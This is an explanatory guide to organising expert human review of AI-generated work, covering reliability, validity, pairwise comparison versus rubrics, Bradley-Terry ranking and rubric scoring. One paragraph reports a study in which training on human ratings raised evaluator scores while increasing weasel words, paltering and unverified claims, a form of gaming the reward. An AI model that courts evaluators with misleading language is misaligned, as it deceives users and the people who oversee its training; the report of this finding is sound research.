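# Structuring expert human review and critique of AI-generated outputs

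## What expert review is for and what makes it good

A reviewer is a person who grades or criticises the output of an AI system, such as a legal memo, a reply to a patient, a change to a program or a mathematical proof. An expert reviewer is qualified in the output's field. AI developers use expert reviews to compare and train their systems. People who use these systems at work rely on expert reviews before they send a document to a client or file a note in a patient's record.

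### Why some work needs a human judge

Plenty of AI work needs no reviewer because software can check it, for example by comparing a sum with an answer key or running code to see whether it prints the expected result. *You Could Be Next*, a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 carried in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), contrasts code with financial analysis and advertising copy, which have no objective test of quality. In law, the result of a case is a poor guide to the quality of a brief. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench*, a set of 30 legal tasks with judgements from 51 lawyers, that a strong brief may lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, while a weak one may win because the law plainly favours its side.

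Where automatic tests do exist, they cover only part of the quality. Code can pass its tests and still fail a maintainer's review. A model can also reach the right answer through faulty logic, which a check on the final answer will not catch. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this "spurious reasoning". Early evidence suggests that much real use is hard to test automatically. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that classification and question answering, which automatic metrics handle well, made up about 18% of customers' requests to OpenAI's models, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Those shares describe one company's customers in the days of GPT-3, and today's mix may well differ. The same researchers found that this gap affected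 quality. Human labellers preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, a model trained on human judgements, 78% and 79% of the time over those of two versions of GPT-3 trained on public collections of language tasks, which lean towards what is easy to score.

Fluent writing also makes errors harder to find. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a three-round study of chatbot answers, reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and better written. Omissions are even harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, points out that the clinician has to recognise something that is not on the page. This is one reason to use a reviewer who knows the field, since a lay reader can read a tidy clinical note without knowing that it should have mentioned an allergy.

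### Three uses of a review

Expert review can help evaluate an AI system, train one, or decide whether a single piece of work may be used. One JudgmentBench task is to write a memo identifying which provisions of a services agreement a change of control of the company would trigger. Suppose two AI systems each write that memo.

- A law firm that is choosing between the systems needs a ranking. It wants to know whose memos are better over this and many similar tasks, and it can manage without knowing why.
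- A developer that wants to train one of the systems on lawyers' opinions needs a great many labels, and needs them to be consistent, because labels that contradict one another teach the system little.
- A partner who must send one memo to a client tomorrow needs a list of faults: the clause that the memo missed, the notice period that it got wrong, and what would follow if the client relied on it.

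AI drafts that reviewers rate highly may still need editing before anyone can use them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Raters often judged the drafts at least as good as clinicians' own replies for clarity and adequacy of information. In live pilots, however, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them before sending. Most of the 35 studies used simulated or de-identified messages, so the two findings rest on different material. They are still compatible, because a draft can read better than the average human reply and contain a sentence that should not be sent to a particular patient.

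The editing is worth the effort. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, which predates today's language models, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulated trials of newer systems, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note. Some errors remained after review, so whoever approves such a note also has to consider how much harm a missed error could do.

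To train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first ask people to choose between outputs. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs so that the difference between two scores predicts which output a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model over many rounds of trial and error so that its outputs score higher.

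Consistency matters because the reward model can learn a standard only to the extent that the labels reflect it. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on their choices predicted those labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy. The labellers' preferences matter too. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values at large. If that group rewards the wrong thing, the model will learn to produce it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after this kind of training. Afterwards, more than 80% of its responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline, but misleading language also became more common. On questions that tested political neutrality, weasel words rose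 by 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) by about 4% each.

Even within one project, the instructions for reviewers can depend on how their reviews will be used. For requests that were potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since those were what the team cared about in the end. Developers commonly use one set of criteria for both purposes. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), for example, describes contractors writing scoring guides used both to teach models and to evaluate them. Using the same criteria for both is risky because a system trained towards a scoring guide will tend to do well on it, whether or not its work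 has improved in the respects that the guide leaves out.

The people who review AI outputs have changed as the models have improved. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance site, and Scale AI, a data company. They chose contractors who did well on a screening test for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text, and had them rank between four and nine outputs for each request. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But according to *You Could Be Next*, chatbots trained on ratings of this kind became good at sounding clever while remaining too unreliable for much practical work, and AI companies turned to professionals who could write down what good work in their fields consists of. Mercor, a recruitment start-up founded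 in 2023, told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. They grade work such as financial memos and legal briefs against detailed criteria. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* mentions a rate of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist, and according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys by October 2026.

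### Reliability and validity

A good review is both reliable and valid. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent reviews of the same output agree. Validity is how well a review measures the quality its organisers want to measure.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Suppose two lawyers read the change-of-control memo, find it thorough and well organised, and each give it nine out of ten. Neither opens the agreement itself, so both miss that the memo omits a provision in an annex. A third lawyer who read the memo in the same way would only make everyone more confident in the mistaken verdict.

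The clearest measured case involves automated graders, which are AI models that score outputs in place of people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them over roughly 541,000 judgements. Two graders already in commercial use had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, so they gave almost the same verdicts when asked again. The same two also had a severe position bias, above 0.10 on the study's measure, meaning that the order of the answers affected which one they chose. Repeating the test would not have exposed this bias, because the graders repeated it too.

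The evidence on human experts is suggestive and harder to interpret. In Yang and colleagues' study, the better legal outputs were usually also longer, so a lawyer could have picked the better memo by picking the longer one. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers regenerated the weaker outputs to reverse which of each pair was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of these comparisons. Assuming that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better output was associated with length. This may be a bias, but Yang and colleagues stress that it may also be sound judgement, because careful legal work covers edge cases and tends to run long.

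The two properties need separate attention because averaging reduces only random error. A reviewer's score can be written as *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the output's true quality, *b* is an error that all the reviewers share (a liking for length, say) and *e* is random error that differs from one review to the next. If *n* reviewers work independently and the organiser averages their scores, the typical size of the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four reviewers halve it, but the shared error doesn't change. Someone comparing systems over hundreds of outputs can therefore tolerate fairly noisy reviewers, but not a shared bias that favours one of the systems. When the decision is about a single memo, there are few scores to average, so both kinds of error matter.

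High agreement among reviewers does not show that an organiser has picked the better ones. Ouyang and colleagues used a test to screen one group of labellers and hired a second group without it. The unscreened labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened group's 72.6%.

Validity is harder to establish than reliability, because expert review is used precisely when there is no answer key. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to address this. One is to find an outside indicator of quality, such as examination marks in mathematics, although in law the obvious indicator, who won the case, is unreliable. The other, which they used, is to create work with known differences in quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write each piece of work at three levels, varying qualities such as analytical depth, precision and completeness, and then tested whether the lawyers'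 judgements recovered the intended order. This method does test validity, but only for the differences built in, and the researchers concede that deliberate faults may not resemble natural ones.

A review can also be valid for one conclusion but not another. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* discusses a study in which licensed health professionals compared chatbot and physician answers to 195 questions from a public online forum. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations and rated its answers "good" or "very good" 3.6 times as often as the physicians'. This is decent evidence of how the answers struck professionals but weak evidence about patient care. The raters were not patients, the chatbot's answers were much longer, and nobody had a full clinical history. The study also did not measure health outcomes, so it could not show whether the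 raters were right.

### Roles and the order of work

A review of any size involves three roles. Reviewers judge the output. An adjudicator settles their disagreements, either by leading a discussion or by deciding alone. A reviser then changes the output in response, and may be the original author, another person or the AI model. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a typical small arrangement in which two paediatricians reviewed GPT-4's work on messages from adolescent patients and their families, and a third resolved the differences. If there are enough people, it is better for the reviser not to be one of the reviewers, since people who have just rewritten a paragraph are less likely to notice its faults.

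The work itself goes best in this order:

1. Choose the question that reviewers will answer, given the use of the review.
2. Write the rubric, the set of criteria against which they will judge.
3. Choose the reviewers and align them on a common standard.
4. Have them review independently, without seeing one another's verdicts.
5. Measure how far they agree.
6. Settle the disagreements that matter.
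7. Revise the output.
8. Recheck it, because a revision can introduce faults of its own.

Agreement between reviewers has to be measured before they discuss their differences. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of a language model's behaviour, two people labelled the model's responses on a five-level rubric without knowing which experimental condition each response came from. They gave the same label 68% of the time. The researchers report agreement from before any discussion because they consider it a reflection of the reliability of the rubric itself. If the two had talked first, the figure would probably have been higher, and it would have depended partly on how readily one of them gave way.

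When a step fails, reviewers may also have to return to an earlier one. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful". Answering required too much guesswork about how someone might later use the text, so the team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. Small reviews can skip steps. The partner with one memo and one evening has no reviewer agreement to measure and no disagreements to resolve, but she still has to decide what she is checking for before she starts and reread the memo after the corrections come back.

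## Choosing the question: scores, comparisons or decisions

The partner with the change-of-control memo could ask a colleague to rate it out of ten, or she could ask whether it covers each provision the deal would trigger, whether it is better than another draft, or whether she can send it. A careful colleague could answer all four questions after one reading, but each answer supports a different conclusion.

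| Form of verdict | Question to the reviewer | What the organiser learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | How good is this output, on a scale? | A rough level of quality | Reviewers use the same scale differently |
| Score on each criterion | How far does the output meet this requirement? | Where the output is strong or weak | Slow, and blind to qualities that nobody listed |
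| Comparison | Which of these two outputs is better? | An order of preference | Cannot show whether either output is good enough |
| Accept or reject | May someone use this output for this purpose? | A decision about one output | Gives no order among the outputs that pass |

Overall scores are quick to collect and easy to average, but one lawyer's seven may be another's five. If each lawyer scores a different batch of memos, the organiser cannot tell whether a batch scored low because the memos were poor or because the lawyer was strict. Asking each lawyer to compare two memos avoids this problem, since a strict lawyer is strict with both. Yang and colleagues also cite the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a value on one thing alone.

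Scores on separate criteria show where an output is weak, and a third party can check each score. But they take longer, and they depend on someone having listed the right criteria beforehand. They are also less independent than they look, because a reviewer who likes a memo overall may give it higher scores on every criterion, which is known as a halo effect.

With an accept-or-reject question, reviewers judge directly whether an output is good enough, so the question has to state the purpose. A memo that is good enough for a discussion between colleagues may not be good enough for a client. Reviewers who agree about every fault in a memo can still disagree about accepting it, because they tolerate different risks.

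There are also intermediate forms. In *HEART* (2026), a comparison of people and language models as emotional supporters, 15 annotators marked their preference between two replies on a five-point scale and gave a reason. Reviewers can also rank several outputs at once, as Ouyang and colleagues' labellers did. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise choices, but because they all come from one person, they carry less weight than 36 independent opinions.

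### From choices to a ranking

A pile of pairwise choices is not yet a ranking, particularly if some pairs have met more often than others. The usual way to turn one into the other is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output or system a positive number *s*, its strength, and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*)

A system three times as strong as another should win three in four comparisons between them. The analyst estimates the systems' strengths by finding the values that make the observed wins most probable.

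Suppose lawyers compare memos from systems A, B and C, with 20 comparisons for each pair. A beats B 15 times, A beats C 14 times and B beats C 12 times, so A has 29 wins, B has 17 and C has 14. The best-fitting strengths are those at which each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A computer finds them by starting from equal strengths and adjusting them repeatedly. In this example, the strengths are about 2.37 for A, 1 for B and 0.81 for C, which gives the ranking A, B, C.

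The fitted model predicts that A beats B 70% of the time, A beats C 75% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time. The lawyers' actual figures were 75%, 70% and 60%. The model cannot match all three because it places the systems on a single scale, and A did better against B than against C even though B did better than C. With 20 comparisons per pair, such a pattern is probably chance. If it persisted over hundreds of comparisons, the systems might have different strengths that a single score for each would hide.

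Only the ratios between strengths matter. If the analyst multiplies all three by ten, every predicted probability stays the same. The scale therefore has no point that means "good enough", and three dangerous memos could produce the same strengths as three excellent ones. Reward models trained on human choices commonly work the same way, and their scores are in effect logarithms of strengths.

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of outputs. Ten memos make 45 pairs and 100 memos make 4,950. Reviewers don't have to judge every pair, because the model can place two memos relative to each other using their comparisons with other memos. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of comparison data from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 100 memos that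 means 1,000 comparisons, with each memo appearing in about 20.

Organisers can choose the pairs at random or let software choose them adaptively, based on earlier results. Advocates of the adaptive method say it needs fewer comparisons. Kinnear and colleagues cite evidence that it also inflates the standard estimate of reliability, which has led many researchers to avoid it. Random pairing is safer for a review whose reliability someone may later question.

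### Lawyers' comparisons against lawyers' scores

Yang and colleagues built JudgmentBench to find out whether rubric scoring or pairwise comparison works better when the same experts use both. Their 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms and gave their time pro bono, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each of the 30 tasks, a lawyer received three outputs, which the researchers had constructed to be excellent, good and intermediate. The lawyers alternated between scoring the three outputs against an expert-written rubric and comparing them in pairs, and never used both methods on the same task. Each method took three judgements per task.

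The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices in about 242 hours. Yang and colleagues value that time at $48,500, counting the firm lawyers at $1,000 an hour and the others at $125.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate per judgement | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

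The rank correlation measures how closely the lawyers' pooled judgements on a task match the intended order of the quality levels. With three levels, it equals 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is backwards. Random orders average zero. By this measure, the comparisons put the levels in the right order on most tasks, while the rubric scores did little better than random ordering. The win rate uses each lawyer's judgements separately. It is the share of pairs in which a lawyer chose the output meant to be better, or gave it the higher score, with tied scores counting as half.

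A win rate of 0.669 looks too modest for a correlation of 0.908. The explanation is that many lawyers judged each pair of levels. There are 90 such pairs (three for each of 30 tasks), so 1,530 choices come to 17 per pair on average. If each choice is right with probability 0.67, independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right is the chance of at least nine correct choices out of 17:

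P(majority right) = Σ C(17, *k*) × 0.67^*k* × 0.33^(17−*k*), summed from *k* = 9 to 17 ≈ 0.93

The same calculation gives 75% for three reviewers and 80% for five, and the observed results are close to the calculated ones. When Yang and colleagues pooled the choices on each task, the better level won in 97% of tasks for excellent against intermediate, 93% for good against intermediate and 83% for excellent against good.

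The assumption of independence also fits the data fairly well. Two people who are each right 66.9% of the time, independently, should favour the same level in about 56% of cases (0.669² + 0.331²). The lawyers did so in 55.3%. The researchers had generated 50 versions of the output for each task and level, so the lawyers were usually looking at different versions, and the 55.3% measures agreement about levels rather than particular texts.

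Adding reviewers would not have fixed the rubric scores in the same way, because a mismatch between the rubric and the intended quality is an error all reviewers share, and averaging does not remove it. The problem probably arose because the criteria seldom separated the outputs. On about three-quarters of criterion-level comparisons, the better and the worse output received the same number of points. The rubric for the change-of-control memo had only three criteria, so two memos could easily meet all of them and still differ in depth. Differences in strictness between lawyers do not explain the problem, because each lawyer scored all three levels of a task.

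Research outside law partly supports using comparisons. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that people judged captions faster and more consistently when comparing them than when rating them directly. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges assessed pieces of advice on a pair of attributes. They agreed on the direction of a difference 74.6% of the time when they scored each piece separately, and 87.7% when they compared each with a human-written reference. For quality, however, the study found that separate scores were already more reliable, so the advantage of comparing may depend on what is being judged. Neither study involved experts judging professional work, so Yang and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant here.

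### Length, order and speed

Length is the most serious complication in that experiment. Always picking the longer output would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The lawyers matched it in 66.9%, so they were clearly not just picking the longer text. But the test with reversed lengths showed that length still mattered a good deal. If an excellent memo had 1,500 words and an intermediate one had 800, the researchers had the model write a new intermediate memo of about 2,200 words, so that it was longer than the excellent one by as much as the old version had been shorter. The twelve lawyers who returned had preferred the excellent output 70.3% of the time before the reversal, but only 43.7% of the time afterwards.

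Yang and colleagues separate the two influences with simple algebra. Let *L* be the advantage of being longer and *Q* the advantage from everything else. The win rate was 0.5 + *Q* + *L* before the reversal and 0.5 + *Q* − *L* afterwards. Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*, hence the 66% share for length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for *Q*'s share running from about 6% to 57%.

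If all of *L* is bias, a lawyer comparing outputs of balanced length would be right 57% of the time. By the majority calculation, 17 such lawyers would get the order right about 72% of the time, and it would take roughly 110 to get back to 93%. This is the pessimistic reading, since part of *L* may be sound judgement. The original preference did not get steadily stronger as differences in length grew. The win rate was 64.0% in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

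The order in which outputs appear can also affect the choice, but it is much easier to deal with. If appearing first is worth *O*, a system's win rate is 0.5 + *Q* + *O* when its output comes first and 0.5 + *Q* − *O* when it comes second. Showing it first half the time makes *O* cancel out. With automated graders, organisers can have each pair judged in both orders, as *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) does, counting a tie as half a win. Human reviewers remember what they have just read, so it is better to randomise the order separately for each of them. Organisers cannot cancel the effect of length this way without changing the outputs, but they can request outputs of similar length from the competing systems, or check whether the result holds among pairs where the usual winner's output is shorter.

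The time saving also needs qualification, because a median of 1.92 minutes is very short for weighing two pieces of legal work. Lawyers saw each output in two of their three comparisons, which saved some reading, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may also have used shortcuts such as judging by length. When the researchers split the evaluations at the median time, the slower comparisons had a win rate of 70.8% and the faster ones 64.9%.

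Comparisons are also faster only per judgement. Three outputs make three pairs, so both methods needed the same number of judgements in this experiment. At the same speeds, ranking 100 memos with 1,000 comparisons would take 32 hours, whereas scoring each memo once would take about eight. For the same 32 hours of work, an organiser could have four lawyers score every memo. Whether that would give a better ranking depends on the rubric, and with the rubrics in this study it probably wouldn't.

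Two features of the experiment limit how far its result applies to other reviews. First, the quality levels came from prompts that raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real drafts are often deep but imprecise, or complete but unclear. Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage for comparisons when an automated grader judged drafts that were strong in some qualities and weak in others, but they did not repeat this test with lawyers. Second, the experiment used only one set of rubrics, from Harvey, a company that makes legal AI software. Another set might have done better, because much depends on how rubrics are written and tested.

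The advantage also varied with experience. The win rate for comparisons was about 19 percentage points higher than for rubric scores among lawyers with four to seven years in practice, and five points higher among those with 20 years or more. The experiment gives good reason to prefer comparisons for ranking legal outputs of this kind, but it does not establish that lawyers' comparisons are better than every possible rubric.

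### When professionals take an hour to choose

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons on a larger scale and at a much slower pace. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the published results cover 220 of them. Each task comes from a professional's actual work and includes that professional's own deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal document. Graders from the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choices in writing.

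Comparisons took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when graders were new to a task. For the main results, the researchers sampled each AI model three times per task and had three people grade each sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Even at one hour each, these would take one full-time professional nearly a year per model.

The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. They acknowledge that graders may have guessed which system had produced an output. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Any organiser who compares AI work with human work will face this problem, because removing these signs would change the work under review.

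Patwardhan and colleagues report average agreement of 70.8% between pairs of human graders, on a measure that gives partial credit. Each grader prefers the model's deliverable, prefers the human's, or calls a tie. When two graders judge the same sample, identical verdicts score 1, opposite preferences score 0, and a tie paired with a preference scores 0.5. Two graders who chose by coin toss, without ties, would average 50%.

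If we ignore ties and assume that every pair has a right answer and that graders err independently, 70.8% agreement means each grader is right about 82% of the time. The equivalent figure for the lawyers in JudgmentBench was 67%. The gap may reflect differences between the pairs as well as the extra hour. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, while JudgmentBench deliberately used differences that were hard to see. Neither study shows how much more accurate the same reviewers would be with more time on the same pairs.

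The main result in *GDPval* is the share of comparisons with professionals that a model wins or ties. In 2025, the best of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports roughly 74% for the top model. These figures don't show what happens when a model loses.

To find that out, Patwardhan and colleagues took deliverables by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version and asked other experts in the occupation to classify them. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 26% were "bad", or unfit for use. In about 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. The remaining ratings, just under half, were "acceptable but subpar". A tally of wins and losses would count a dangerous diagnosis and a usable report that lacks some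 detail equally, as losses.

The study's figures also help to show when an accept-or-reject review saves time. A professional needs an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks from scratch. Suppose instead that she spends 109 minutes reviewing the model's attempt, uses it if it is acceptable and otherwise does the task herself. If *w* is the chance that she accepts it, the expected time in minutes is

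model's time + 109 + (1 − *w*) × 404

Since the model takes only a few minutes, reviewing its output saves time overall once *w* exceeds about 28%. Patwardhan and colleagues use the model's win rate for *w*. The process was 1.12 times as fast as working unaided with GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39%, but slower than working unaided with the older GPT-4o, at 12.5%. Win rate only roughly approximates the acceptance rate. The calculation is too pessimistic because many losing deliverables were usable, but it also leaves out the harm from accepting a catastrophic mistake.

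### Matching the question to the use

A firm choosing between two AI systems should use comparisons, because it needs a ranking. It can pool many judgements, so it can tolerate reviewers who are each right only two times in three. It should compare the systems on the same tasks, randomise which output comes first and keep the outputs similar in length where the work allows.

The firm should also ask whether each output is fit to use, because a comparison cannot show this. Suppose both systems' memos omit the provision in the annex, and one also gets the notice period wrong. Every competent lawyer will prefer the other memo, so it will win all its comparisons even though it would mislead the client. If both memos are good but every reviewer notices that one has a slightly clearer table, that memo may also win every time, because a win rate measures how consistently people prefer an output,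 not how much better it is. Once reviewers have read both memos, they need little extra time to mark each one as usable or not for the stated purpose.

The choice is less settled for developers who are training a model. Pairwise choices can be used directly to train a reward model, and they may capture qualities, such as persuasiveness, that experts recognise but struggle to list. Criteria make it easier to see what the training rewards. Yang and colleagues cite work in medicine and science in which rubric-based rewards outperformed simple overall ratings. They did not train any models themselves, so the success of comparisons in their experiment is not evidence that comparisons make better training data.

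Overall scores are most useful when outputs arrive one at a time over months and the organiser wants to know whether quality is slipping. Each output has no obvious counterpart to compare it with, and rough scores are enough to show a trend. The same reviewers should score throughout, because new reviewers may score differently and make quality appear to change.

For a single piece of work, the right question is whether it may be used for its purpose and what must change first. A checklist of criteria helps because it prompts the reviewer to look for anything missing. A partner with two drafts can first pick the better one, but she still has to judge it on its own before it goes to the client.

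## Writing and testing a rubric

Two lawyers judging whether a memo is "thorough" may mean different things by the word. A rubric replaces it with a list of requirements that both can check. Chen and colleagues distinguish rubrics with an overall score, or a score for each dimension, from atomic rubrics, which list statements that are each true or false of the output. Recent benchmarks of professional work mostly use atomic rubrics, which leave reviewers little room to interpret a scale differently.

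### From expert opinion to criteria

A good way to start is to show experts a few real outputs and ask what they would correct before using them. For *KWBench*, a set of 223 workplace tasks, Maloo (2026) gathered such material through structured consultations. The record for each task includes the expert's reasoning, the facts a competent person would notice, and an average of 8.3 mistakes a model is likely to make.

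One of the tasks is to draft a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer who once sued a former employer. A conventional plan might tell him to take part in code reviews. If he later went to court, he could argue that his colleagues had refused to cooperate. Maloo used this prediction to write a criterion that the engineer must be able to meet every goal in the plan by himself. Because the criterion comes from a predicted failure, reviewers know why it is there, which helps them judge plans that nobody foresaw.

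The next job is to split broad requirements into criteria that each test one thing. Suppose a lawyer proposes this criterion for the change-of-control memo: "The memo explains the customer's termination right clearly and completely." Suppose also that clause 14.2 of the agreement lets the customer terminate within 30 days of being told about a change of control. The criterion could become:

- The memo states that clause 14.2 lets the customer terminate after a change of control.
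- The memo states that the customer has 30 days from notice of the change to do so.
- The memo recommends asking the customer to waive this right before the deal closes.

Two lawyers using the original wording might disagree about whether a memo with the right clause but the wrong deadline passes. Under the new wording, the memo clearly meets the first criterion and fails the second.

In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) told their experts to include the answer in each criterion, so that a reviewer could apply it without looking anything up. "Mentions the capital of Canada" becomes "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa", and if several answers are acceptable, the criterion lists them. The answer matters because a criterion that checks only whether a memo gives a deadline will pass a memo that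 gives the wrong one. In *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested could produce content for over 67% of the items that experts required in long documents, but the best model scored only 26.8% on a measure that also took correctness into account.

A criterion can be precise and still too easy. For a task about announcing layoffs, a weak criterion in *KWBench* requires the response to identify the remaining employees as the audience, which a model can do by restating the request. The improved version also requires the response to explain that they matter most because the company's future depends on them and they may leave. Another improved criterion requires three facts: a six-point fall in engagement, job security as the top concern, and a second layoff in 18 months. A reviewer who finds only two has to guess whether that is enough, so it would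 be better to split this criterion.

A rubric can have too many criteria. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) piloted rubrics of different lengths for *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Short rubrics missed core content, while long ones spread the marks over minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so the team used 30 for every case.

### Points and penalties

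HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, shows how criteria become a score. It has 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). Its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria. Each criterion has a positive or negative point value, and a person or an AI model marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The values run from −10 to +10 (*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026). A criterion with negative points describes a fault, so "met" means that the output has the fault.

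Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give the scoring rule that they apply to these rubrics:

score = (sum of the points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose someone writes that her father's face is drooping and his speech is slurred, which are signs of a stroke. An invented rubric for the reply might be:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call emergency services now | +10 | Yes |
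| Tells her to note when the symptoms began | +5 | Yes |
| Tells her not to give him food or drink | +5 | No |
| Suggests giving him aspirin | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of a possible 20, or 35%. The denominator excludes the penalty so that a reply with every merit and no faults scores 100%. A reply that only suggested aspirin would score −40%.

The ranking of two replies can depend on the size of a penalty. A second reply that says only "call emergency services now" scores 50% and beats the first. With a penalty of −4, the first reply would have won with 55%. *GAPS* (2025), a competing medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for weighting one criterion above another. The criticism is fair, although medical guidelines will not always determine how many points to deduct for an error. Rubric writers can test a weight by showing experts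 pairs of outputs whose order depends on it and asking which they would rather use. If the experts consistently choose the output with the lower score, the weight is wrong.

Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by giving all their criteria equal weight, but acknowledge that this ignores differences in clinical severity. By contrast, experts for *Xpertbench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, label each criterion essential, important or optional and also give it a weight from 1 to 10.

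Penalties can also outweigh the points a reply earns. A reply that earned all 20 positive points but triggered three 8-point penalties would score −20%, while a blank page would score zero. Abdoli and colleagues report that totals on their benchmark are typically negative, partly because they chose questions that models get wrong. A blank page would therefore outscore the typical response. Before using a rubric with penalties, an organiser should score a blank page and a flawed but useful output to check whether the useful output scores higher.

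Penalties make it easy to count one error twice. If the memo's rubric gives 5 points for the correct 30-day deadline and deducts 8 for a wrong one, a memo that says 60 days scores 13 points lower than a correct memo, while one that omits the deadline scores only 5 points lower. The rubric's author may want this, since a wrong deadline can do more harm than a missing one. It is a problem when two experts add the criteria separately and nobody notices the combined effect.

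### General and task-specific rubrics

A rubric can cover one output, such as a reply to a particular patient, or a whole class of outputs, such as all summaries of legal cases. Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused HealthBench to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, and 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. The rest came from HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. One of the 34 covers emergency referrals.

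General criteria are easier to test because reviewers can apply the same wording to many outputs. Physicians have made 60,896 judgements of HealthBench responses against its 34 consensus criteria, enough to show which ones cause disagreement. Testing each of the other 48,000 or so criteria this way would be impractical.

General rubrics also take less time to write per output. Ruan and colleagues' experts spent more than ten hours on the rubric for summaries of legal cases, which has about 26 items, but the benchmark uses it for 100 cases, or roughly six minutes per case. However, a general item such as "states the remedy sought" doesn't contain the answer, so the researchers had to compare each output with a reference summary written by a person. Summarising a complex case can itself take a legal practitioner more than ten hours. A general rubric therefore saves time only if good references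 already exist or the reviewer can check the facts quickly.

Some task-specific criteria express the same requirement. *Health-SCORE* (2026) grouped HealthBench's criteria by meaning and condensed them into 29 general ones. Two experts checked 500 of the group assignments and found 95% correct. However, a reviewer applying a general criterion about staying faithful to the evidence still has to work out what the evidence was in a particular case.

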